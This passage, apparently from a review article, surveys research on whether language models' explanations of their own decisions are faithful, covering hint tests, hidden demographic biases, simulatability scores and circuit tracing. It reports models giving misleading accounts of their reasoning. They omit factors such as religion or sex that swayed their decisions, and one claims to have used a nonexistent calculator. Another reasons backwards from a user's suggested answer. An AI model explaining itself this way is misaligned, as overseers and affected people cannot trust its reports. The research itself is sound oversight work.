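| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Each man's wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and gave the ambiguity of the question as its reason. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had made the model avoid judgements about people when the question indicated their social status. GPT-4o scored −0.34 on this question. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 because its explanations cited the concept with the largest effect, though they hardly ever mentioned wealth. A model can therefore score well despite a serious omission, so readers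 also need the results for each concept.

The average scores on 30 social bias questions were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o, but the uncertainty ranges overlap too much for this ranking to be reliable. Scores on 30 medical questions were lower, at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for factors that explanations omit. They tested seven models on job applications, loan applications and university admissions. For each task, a language model read 30 inputs and proposed attributes that might affect decisions. Their software then produced two versions of many applications, one emphasising a proposed attribute and the other removing or reversing it. The neighbourhood was therefore a whole set of applications, each varied in one attribute.

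An attribute counted as an unmentioned bias if changing it moved significantly more decisions in one direction than in the other, and if the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. The researchers use "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or unfair. The effects they found were between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. All the unmentioned gender effects favoured women, and all the unmentioned effects of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The search also found factors that earlier manual studies had not covered, such as a preference for formally written loan applications in two of the models.

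Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and an acceptable weakness in the other.

This is strong evidence about the model but weaker evidence about any single explanation. A difference of 3.7 points over 2,500 applications is about 93 extra approvals, so religion made no difference to most applicants. The model also answered each version only once, so some decisions would have changed by chance. An applicant whose explanation omits religion can't tell whether religion affected their own result.

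The test may also pass explanations that mention a factor only to deny its influence. *Biases in the Blind Spot* counts a remark that an attribute is "not a factor" as a mention. Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote that an applicant's background was irrelevant to the loan, so the paper left some attributes off its list of the model's unmentioned biases. If an attribute did affect the decision, denying its influence is worse than not mentioning it.

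### Reversed questions

Contradictory answers can reveal a problem even when the experimenter adds no hint and edits no attribute. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", with each question asked separately. The neighbourhood of each question contained only its reverse. The pairs were chosen so that answering yes to both or no to both would be a contradiction.

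Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 responses, and one response included the correct explanation that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, which it is, the model still answered no in 126 of 200 responses. The explanation in one of these was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either explanation might look reasonable alone, but no single rule supports both answers.

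The researchers flagged a pair only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one version than on the other and the error fitted a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49% of pairs. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small allowance for extended thinking. The rates depend on the quality of the questions. Earlier versions of the dataset, which contained more ambiguous questions, produced rates of 3.2% to 19.6%.

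Both explanations in a flagged pair may still be faithful. Rewording a question could lead the model to recall different facts, and each explanation would then accurately report the facts recalled. In the typical model with enough flagged pairs to analyse, about half of the pairs were inconsistent only in their facts, so a difference in recall could explain them. But in 18% of pairs the model used the same facts and changed its argument, which a difference in recall cannot explain.

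### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

An explanation can leave out an influence and still be right about everything it includes. Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint studies therefore wrongly classify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. The computation inside a network runs along many paths, and a short text can describe only some of them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, takes a similar view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It considers complete faithfulness in every situation a very demanding standard that most safety analyses may not need, and recommends treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than a narrative.

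Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses that followed the hint would mention it. With a hint attributed to a professor, this chance rose to almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16. They conclude that the hint probably shapes the reasoning every time, even though the model mentions it only sometimes.

However, the chance of at least one mention increases with k for any model that ever mentions the hint. If each response independently had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses would be 1 − 0.87^16, or about 89%. A user normally sees only one response, which would omit the hint 87% of the time. For the three small models tested, extra responses made little difference when the hint was in metadata or took the form of black squares beside an answer.

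Their other experiment is more informative. It separates the influence that a hint has directly on the answer from the influence that passes through the chain of thought. Let x be the question and x_h the question with the hint, and let c and c_h be the chains of thought that the model writes for them. If p(x, c) is the probability of the hinted answer given a question and a chain of thought, then

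direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The indirect effect is measured by giving the model the original question and the chain of thought it wrote after seeing the hint. With the professor's hint, this effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the chains of thought did not mention the hint. The chain of thought therefore helped produce the answer and was not just a justification added afterwards.

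But a chain of thought that built a misleading case for the hinted answer would have the same effect. The experiment shows that the reasoning text mattered, but not that it fairly explained why the model reasoned that way. An omission is more serious when the missing factor has a large effect or is what the reader wants to know about. In the bake sale question, wealth had about 20 times as much effect on GPT-4o as the behaviour that its explanations cited. An explanation that leaves out gender doesn't help a nursing candidate who asks whether gender affected the result, even if it is accurate about everything else.

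### Whether the changed inputs are realistic

Inserting words can produce text that nobody would write. Parcalabescu and Frank illustrate the method with the statement "3! = 2x3", which an edit turns into "3! = one times 2x3". They also report that Atanasova and colleagues acknowledged that an insertion may lead the model to base its new decision on a different part of the input. An explanation that omits the inserted words could then be correct.

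Later designs reduce this problem. Madsen and colleagues marked the missing words instead of deleting them, told the model that some words might be missing, and allowed it to answer "unknown". Matton and colleagues changed whole concepts so that the edited input would read like an ordinary question. They also criticised the earlier method for grading only the explanation of the edited input, which may reveal little about the explanation of the original. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, a judge model rejected 42% of the proposed attributes because the edits would also have changed something else. Some odd combinations remained, such as an applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation.

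An unfaithful explanation of a strange input still counts as a failure, but the failure rate is hard to apply to ordinary inputs, which belong to a different neighbourhood. Anthropic describes its scenarios as somewhat contrived, and a mention rate of 25% for planted hints is not an estimate of how often Claude's explanations are faithful in normal use.

### Whether consistency reveals the process

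Parcalabescu and Frank object that all such tests compare a model's outputs with each other, and so measure self-consistency, which they consider necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model might use different parts of its network to choose an answer and to explain it, and still produce outputs that agree. It might also contradict itself while using the same parts for both. They argue that judging whether a self-explanation is faithful requires examining the model's internals, and that even then it is unclear how much answering and explaining would have to share.

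The objection is convincing when an explanation passes, because the model could match the explanation on every input tested and still use a different process, as with the two sorting programs. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues accept this and call what they measure "behavioural faithfulness". The objection is weaker when an explanation fails. If swapping the genders reverses the model's preference, the claim that gender made no difference is false, whatever happened inside the network.

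Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP, which uses SHAP to score how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation. The more closely the two sets of scores match, the more consistent the model is. CC-SHAP requires no specially written edits, although SHAP itself masks parts of the input. Parcalabescu and Frank present it as a step closer to the model's workings but still call it a measure of self-consistency. It also does not account for what the explanation claims. Two contradictory explanations, "her gender was decisive" and "her gender was irrelevant", might both depend heavily on the word "woman" in the question.

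### When models stop following hints

A hint can be used to test an explanation only if it changed the model's answer. As models become better at ignoring wrong hints, fewer explanations can be tested this way. Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its models, have described the company's hint tests as uninformative for some later versions of Claude because those models seldom used the hints.

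Dhoot and colleagues found that all eleven models still followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, but the effect was very weak for some of them. For gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 it was 3 percentage points, or about two of the 60 questions. A model that never follows a hint provides no evidence about whether it would admit to following one.

Tests of factors already in the question avoid this problem, because an applicant's gender or religion can influence a model that ignores every planted answer. Reversed questions don't need hints either, but their failure rates can also become very low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself on 0.04% of the reversed pairs, yet in Anthropic's study it failed to mention 75% of the hints it used. The 0.04% is a share of all the pairs tested, including thousands where nothing went wrong, whereas the 75% covers only answers that a hint had influenced.

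## Experiments that use the explanation to predict nearby decisions

In another kind of experiment, an observer reads the explanation and tries to predict what the model will decide on other inputs. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the explanation's simulatability. The method works for any decision, whether or not a hint or bias influenced it.

### Precision and generality

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to natural-language explanations. Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" If the model answers no, it is right about penguins, but its explanation has misled the reader about how it answers such questions.

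The researchers had language models write follow-up questions for each explanation. Readers then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. They had to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant and use ordinary human knowledge to fill any gaps. If it implied no answer, the researchers left the question out. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave the answer that the reader expected:

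precision = correct predictions / questions for which the reader can make a prediction

A model that explains an answer with "All birds can fly" might then be asked whether penguins, ostriches, sparrows, gulls and bats can fly. The explanation implies nothing about bats, so the reader makes four predictions, all of them yes. If the model answers yes only for sparrows and gulls, two of the four predictions are correct, so precision is 50%.

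An explanation could achieve high precision by implying almost nothing, so Chen and colleagues also measured generality. They defined it as 1 minus the average similarity between two of the questions that the reader can answer from the explanation. "All birds can fly" has higher generality than "eagles can fly" because it applies to more varied questions. They found almost no correlation between generality and precision.

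The study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning. With human readers, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. In one failure, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explained that people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it gave the opposite answer.

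People's plausibility ratings would not have caught such failures, because their correlation with an explanation's precision was only about 0.01 to 0.02. Disagreement among the raters can't account for this, since their ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38. Precision did fall for bad explanations, dropping from 83.4% to 38.2% when Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had not chosen.

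### Why the predictions need a baseline

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well the reader would have done without the explanation. Tossing a coin gives 50% on yes/no questions, and a reader who knows the model's original answer can often do better than that. Chen and colleagues measured only predictions made with the explanation, so their figures don't show how much the explanation contributed.

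*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore has each observer make two predictions. Both times the observer sees the original question, the model's answer and the new question, but only the second time does the observer also see the explanation. The paper divides the improvement by the largest improvement that was possible, and calls the result normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

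If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it adds 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, so NSG is 30%. An NSG of 100% means that every prediction made with the explanation was correct. A negative NSG means that the observer predicted more accurately without the explanation.

The loan model shows why the baseline matters. It approves anyone with an income of at least 40, or at least 25 with a guarantor. Suppose an observer knows only that the model approved our applicant, who has an income of 30 and a guarantor. The observer therefore predicts approval for everyone. After reading the explanation "because there is a guarantor", the observer predicts approval for exactly the people who have one. The table covers two people at each whole-number income, one with a guarantor and one without.

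| Incomes tested | Cases | Correct without the explanation | Correct with it | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 to 34 | 18 | 9 | 18 | 100% |
| 16 to 44 | 58 | 25 | 44 | 58% |
| 20 to 60 | 82 | 57 | 56 | −4% |

In the last row, the observer is right about 68% of people when given the explanation, but would have got one more case right without it.

The result also depends on what the observer knows in the baseline. When the researchers withheld the model's original answer as well as its explanation, the gain for Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, went from the lowest in its family to the highest. The model gave the same answer to almost every question in a dataset, so an observer who had seen one answer could already predict most of the others.

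### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of questions

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. They turned each record into a short description and a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease.

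In the six tabular datasets, the neighbourhood of a question consisted of other records that differed from it in at most two features. The researchers balanced each neighbourhood to include a mix of correct answers. Taking the comparison cases from the data avoided some of the impossible combinations that automatic editing can produce. For example, when the researchers applied the concept-swapping method of Matton and colleagues to the breast cancer data, one edit produced a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later.

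Five language models acted as predictors. On average, explanations from each of the 18 models improved the predictors' performance. NSG ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The table shows five of the 18 models, and its last column gives the share of explanations after which all five predictors were wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All predictors wrong |
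|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Larger models did not reliably give better explanations. NSG rose with every increase in size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models. Allowing more reasoning before the answer helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly and made no clear difference to GPT-5.2.

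The subject mattered more. Averaged over all models, NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. For Gemma 3 12B, NSG was −30.4% on the dilemmas, although it averaged 33.7% over all seven datasets. A model can therefore have a good average even if readers would do better to ignore its explanations on one subject.

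Each model answered each question only once, so chance accounts for some of the failures. To estimate this effect, the researchers sampled repeated answers from two models and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always predicted the model's most common answer to each question. Its NSG would have been 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations scored about 35% for both, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

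### Explanations that misled every predictor

The researchers call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. They report rates for ten of the models, from 5.8% to 15.1%. The label is slightly too strong, because the definition doesn't require any of the predictors to have been right beforehand. Some of these explanations may have failed to correct a mistake instead of causing one.

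GPT-5.2 gave a misleading explanation of its choice in a dilemma about a self-driving car with failed brakes. The car could continue into a barrier and kill the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. The men and women had matching occupations. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same reversal. Both models chose the outcome in which the men died in both versions, and neither model's explanation mentioned sex.

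In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, and gave her executive job as the main reason. It predicted the opposite for a black, divorced woman whose record was otherwise the same. The explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it was incomplete. But it is unclear which of the two features changed the answer, because both changed at once. This is a drawback of using real records instead of editing one feature at a time.

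In the income questions, highly misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation differed between the two records, but about equally common whether or not sex, race or age differed. The models seem to have had more trouble describing how they used the features most relevant to the task, and concealed social bias does not seem to be the usual cause of misleading explanations.

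### How the permitted distance changes the result

The main experiment in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* allowed up to two features to differ, and an appendix reports what happened when this limit varied. The researchers used explanations from Qwen 3 32B and drew 500 pairs from each of the six tabular datasets at limits of one, three and five changed features. NSG fell steadily as the distance grew, though the explanations still helped.

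This is direct evidence that self-explanations can be more useful close to the original input than further away. It fits the idea of local faithfulness, and the loan explanation showed a similar pattern. A likely reason is that an explanation of a decision about one patient covers that patient's features, and each further change introduces something the explanation may not cover.

The experiment implies that a score measured on inputs within two changes of the original is likely to overstate how much the same explanations would help with inputs that differ in five. It does not test the no free lunch theorem, because the theorem concerns the largest error and NSG is based on average errors. It also does not show whether the ranking of rival explanations would reverse as the neighbourhood grew, because it followed one model's explanations and did not compare different explanations of the same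 decision.

### Different predictors and human users

Simulatability depends on the predictor as well as the explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Qwen 3 32B's accuracy as a predictor rose from 65.0% to 76.9% when it was given the explanations, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 79.4% to 84.2%. The gains still differ after normalizing, with an NSG of 34% for Qwen and 23% for Gemini. However, the predictors largely agreed on which models gave the more helpful explanations.

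Part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict too many changes. When the decision had stayed the same, predictors without the explanation wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the predictor. With the explanation, this fell to between 12% and 20%. An explanation could have some of this effect just by making the original decision sound well supported, even if it gave the wrong reasons.

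Hong and Roth (2026) tested people as well as language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* For each of 50 questions that GPT-4 had answered, participants predicted its answers to seven follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. The researchers called the model a "robot" and told participants to predict the robot's answer, not the one they believed was correct. The explanations made the predictions of both the human participants and the language-model judges more accurate. Participants also explained in writing how they made their predictions, and their comments suggest that they used the explanations.

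This study used several methods to generate follow-up questions. Some had language models write new questions freely, as Chen and colleagues did. Others made controlled changes to the original, such as turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?" or replacing a key word with a related one. Explanations helped the weaker of two judge models most often on questions with a replaced word. For the stronger judge, changes such as "all" to "some" produced some of the largest and most stable gains. How useful the same explanations appeared therefore depended on how the researchers built the neighbourhood, and the best neighbourhood for showing a gain differed between the judges.

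The weaker judge gained about 30 percentage points from explanations and the stronger judge about 15. Hong and Roth attribute the difference to the stronger judge's higher starting accuracy. On questions with added background facts, for instance, it was right 62.7% of the time without an explanation, compared with 40.5% for the weaker judge. The weaker judge's score is below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes/no questions, so declining to guess probably counted as a failure. If so, some of the gain may have come from judges being more willing to guess rather than guessing better.

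An explanation that helps a weak observer predict a model's decisions can also make a strong observer's predictions worse. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated unexpected behaviour in real conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread the function randomNum(max, min), which returned whole numbers from 2 to 11 when given 10 and 2. The model misstated this range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", it made the error only once in 30 responses, so the names had caused the misreading.

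The researchers then trained models to explain such behaviour and gave the explanations to other models, which had to predict whether particular edits would change it. Weak predictors improved, but strong ones got worse, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A strong predictor can already work out a lot from the conversation. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the conversation and the proposed edit, scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same explanations would have seemed helpful in a study that used only weak predictors.

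### Which kind of explanation helps most

Because simulatability depends only on predictions, researchers can use it to compare different kinds of explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth compared self-explanations with feature attributions put into words. Three small models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. For the attributions, the researchers altered parts of the passage to see which ones influenced the answer, then inserted the top result into a template such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

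The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
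| Most influential word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Quoting the most influential sentence helped the predictor much more than giving it the model's own after-the-fact explanation. Quoting only the word or phrase that the method ranked most influential was almost useless, probably because it gave the predictor too little context. Rewriting the attributions as more fluent prose with GPT-4o mini removed most of the benefit of quoting a sentence.

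Chains of thought do not always have a large advantage. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between chains of thought and explanations written afterwards. In the January study, explanations written afterwards did slightly better with both judges. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that the explanations Qwen 3 models gave to users were consistently more helpful than the models' private reasoning. The reasoning was about five times as long, which may have made the relevant parts harder to find.

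These studies used different models, tasks and follow-up questions, so the disagreement has several possible causes. One is that a second question about the same passage is a different kind of neighbour from a patient record with two changed features. A chain of thought about a passage may contain facts relevant to both questions. Hong and Roth give an example of a helpful chain of thought, which included the fact that the passage did not mention the office named in the follow-up question. This helped GPT-5 mini predict correctly that the model would decline to answer, but it is mainly information about the passage.

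### Whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider

If explanations help partly by supplying facts about the task, another model's explanation might help just as much. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. It used the three best models from each family.

| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
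|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations were better in every family, even when the other model was stronger. One example concerned an employee who was new to a company, badly paid and in a junior position. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would leave. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time at the company, and Claude her low pay and position given her age and education. The researchers compared her with a woman who had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that the second woman would stay, and Claude that she would leave. All five predictors got both answers right when they read each model's own explanation, and both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

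However, the difference is small, as the substituted explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the gain from the models' own. Hong and Roth's June study found similarly that Llama's chains of thought improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 20.3 points for those models' own. Most of the predictive information in these explanations is therefore not specific to the model that wrote them.

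Each substituted explanation was also written to justify the outside model's own answer, which happened to be the same, rather than to explain the model under test. An outsider that had studied the tested model's past decisions might have done better, so the comparison does not show whether the model had any information about itself that a well-informed outsider could not learn. Mayne, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage may arise because models can inspect their own reasoning in some way, or only because they learned facts about their own behaviour during training.

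A stricter test gives a model and a different model the same evidence about the first model's behaviour, then compares their predictions. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 24,000 examples of how edits changed Qwen's behaviour, and did the same with examples of Llama's. A model with private knowledge of itself should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, but neither model did so. The researchers suggest that such an advantage may be fragile, or may appear only after more training, once both models have learned the target's general patterns of behaviour.

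*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite result. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conduct, such as whether it had lied or flattered the user. They measured how often it scored a case with the behaviour higher than one without it, where guessing would give 0.5. It scored 0.907 on average, while two larger outside models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647.

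This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because an outside model without that training scored 0.828 by reading the conversations. The trained outsiders may have scored low partly because the training suited them badly, and not only because they lacked access to the other model's internals. The gap between 0.907 and 0.828 is probably a better guide to the advantage, although the two models being compared differed in training. This result and Karvonen and colleagues' could both be correct, since detecting a lie that a model has already told is a different task from predicting the effect of an edit.

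### Asking a model for the smallest change that would reverse its decision

In the experiments described so far, the observer works out what an explanation implies. A tester can instead ask the model to give a changed input on which it would have decided differently. This answer is called a self-generated counterfactual explanation. The tester can check it by submitting the changed input in a new conversation, because a model that still has its earlier claim in context might just repeat it.

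Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), require a counterfactual to be valid, meaning that the change reverses the decision, and minimal, meaning that it changes no more than is necessary to do so.

For the loan applicant with an income of 30 and a guarantor, the smallest whole-number drop in income that leads to a refusal is 6, to 24. The table shows how a model's answer could meet or fail each requirement when only income may change.

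| Claim about the applicant | Valid | Minimal |
|---|---|---|
| "I would have refused you with an income of 24" | Yes | Yes |
| "I would have refused you with an income of 5" | Yes | No |
| "I would have refused you with an income of 28" | No | No |

The claim about an income of 5 is true but nearly useless, because it doesn't show where between 5 and 30 the decision changes. The claim about 28 is more harmful because it looks precise, and an applicant whose income might fall to 28 would worry for no reason.

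Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked models for counterfactuals, both with and without requiring the smallest possible change. Without that requirement, the models usually gave valid counterfactuals but changed the input far more than necessary. With it, they usually changed the input too little to alter the decision. The models could evidently find an input that was clearly across the decision boundary, but could not locate the boundary itself. Prompting them to consider several candidates and reason about how they would decide each one made almost no difference.

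Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested models of several families and sizes in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* Some models struggled to produce a counterfactual at all. When they did produce one, their decision on the changed input often differed from the one they had claimed they would make.

These failures are compatible with the positive NSG results. An explanation that mentions income can help an observer predict many decisions without locating the threshold, as "the income was high enough" does for someone who earns 60. Finding the smallest change that would alter a decision requires accuracy exactly where the decision changes. A refused applicant often wants to know that smallest change, and a lender could find it more reliably by running the model on changed applications than by asking a language model to estimate it.

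### What predictions cannot show about the process

An explanation can support correct predictions and still describe the wrong process. For example, an insertion-sort explanation of a merge sort would receive a perfect score however wide the neighbourhood. Karvonen and colleagues include this limit in their definition, which treats an explanation as a testable claim about behaviour rather than an account of the internal computation. Substituting another model's explanations still produces about 90% of the gain, so a high score can't show that the stated reasons produced the decision.

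An accurate explanation can also receive a low score if the observer already predicts every answer correctly, because no explanation can then improve the result. Explanations that express uncertainty are hard to score too. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2's explanation was that it had chosen "arbitrarily" between two equal outcomes. That may have been accurate, but only repeated runs could confirm it.

Realistic comparison cases also make it hard to separate features that occur together in the data. Suppose a model predicts that employees will stay if their salaries are high, but its explanation gives their senior positions as the reason. In the employee records, no executive has a low salary. An observer who relies on the explanation will therefore correctly expect the model to predict that executives will stay, although the model never used position. To expose the error, a tester would need to describe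 an executive on a low salary, which is the kind of unrealistic case that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* set out to avoid.

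## Comparisons of explanations with the model's internal computation

Researchers have to look inside the network to check what an explanation implies about the decision path. They can trace which internal values led to an answer, or alter those values, or the weights that produce them, and see whether the answer changes. For either method, they first have to turn the explanation into a claim about the internals. For example, "I carried the 1" implies that the network represents the carried digit somewhere and that the answer depends on it.

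### How circuit tracing works

Researchers call the numbers that a network computes while it processes a text its activations. Individual neurons are hard to interpret, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore substitute components that are easier to read. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neurons, using millions of units of which only about a hundred are active at each token. Many units correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. Researchers call these units "features", but they are parts of the network and not of its input.
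2. Put these features in place of the neurons to form a "replacement model". For the prompt under study, add corrections for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and hold fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens it draws on. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the strength of the connection.
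4. Discard the features that have little influence on the answer. This typically removes nine-tenths of them and reduces the share of behaviour explained by only 20%.
5. Suppress or swap features in the original model, and check whether its answer changes as the diagram predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step. The diagram also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so an explanation that mentioned only the two-step route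 would be correct but incomplete.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The same study compared a traced computation with the model's own account of it. When asked for 36 + 59, Claude answered 95. The trace showed that it combined the results of two parallel calculations. One estimated the sum at about 92 by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The other found the last digit from a memorised table of one-digit sums, in which 6 + 9 ends in 5.

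When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They also traced the answer within this conversation and found the same features as before. The last digit does come from 6 + 9, as Claude said, but the trace shows a rough estimate where Claude described carrying the 1. As with the two sorting programs, a test of simulatability would not reveal the error.

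Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while a separate part of the learning process shaped how it adds. The trace is incomplete, so it doesn't rule out carrying. But an experiment on the original model gives evidence that Claude used the memorised table. Claude was completing a citation to volume 36 of a journal and had to add 36 to 1959 to get the year. Replacing the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

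### Real and invented steps in a chain of thought

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three chains of thought. In one, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, and the trace showed that it really did work from the square root of 64. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the trace showed no sign of a calculation.

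In the third, a user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4" and "divide by 5" moved its response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's reasoning changed to reach the new one, whereas it found the correct square root whatever the user suggested.

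Like the hint experiments, that last check requires only changing the inputs. The trace also shows that Claude used the hint by working backwards from it. It does not show why Claude used the hint, because the method holds attention patterns fixed.

### Unlearning the steps of an explanation

Researchers can remove the knowledge that an explanation cites instead of tracing the computation. Deleting a sentence from a chain of thought is not enough, because the model may still have the same information in its weights. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) changed the weights. They had a model write a chain of thought for a multiple-choice question and split the chain into sentences. For each sentence, they trained a fresh copy of the model to assign lower probability to that sentence's content words.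 They then asked the altered copy the same question, without a chain of thought.

If y is the original answer, M the original model and M(i) the copy that has unlearned sentence i, the importance of the sentence is

p(y | M) − p(y | M(i))

Tutek and colleagues count the whole chain of thought as faithful if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer. They also checked whether unlearning had damaged the model more broadly by measuring its general knowledge, which hardly changed, and its answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset.

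That second check matters because a chain of thought has about five sentences, so about five chances for an accidental change. The table gives the results for StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several facts. The last column is an estimate of how often at least one of five accidental changes would alter an answer, if the changes were independent.

| Model | Answer changed after unlearning any sentence | Other answers changed per sentence | Estimated accidental changes over five sentences |
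|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 31% | 4.3% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71% | 3.1% | 15% |
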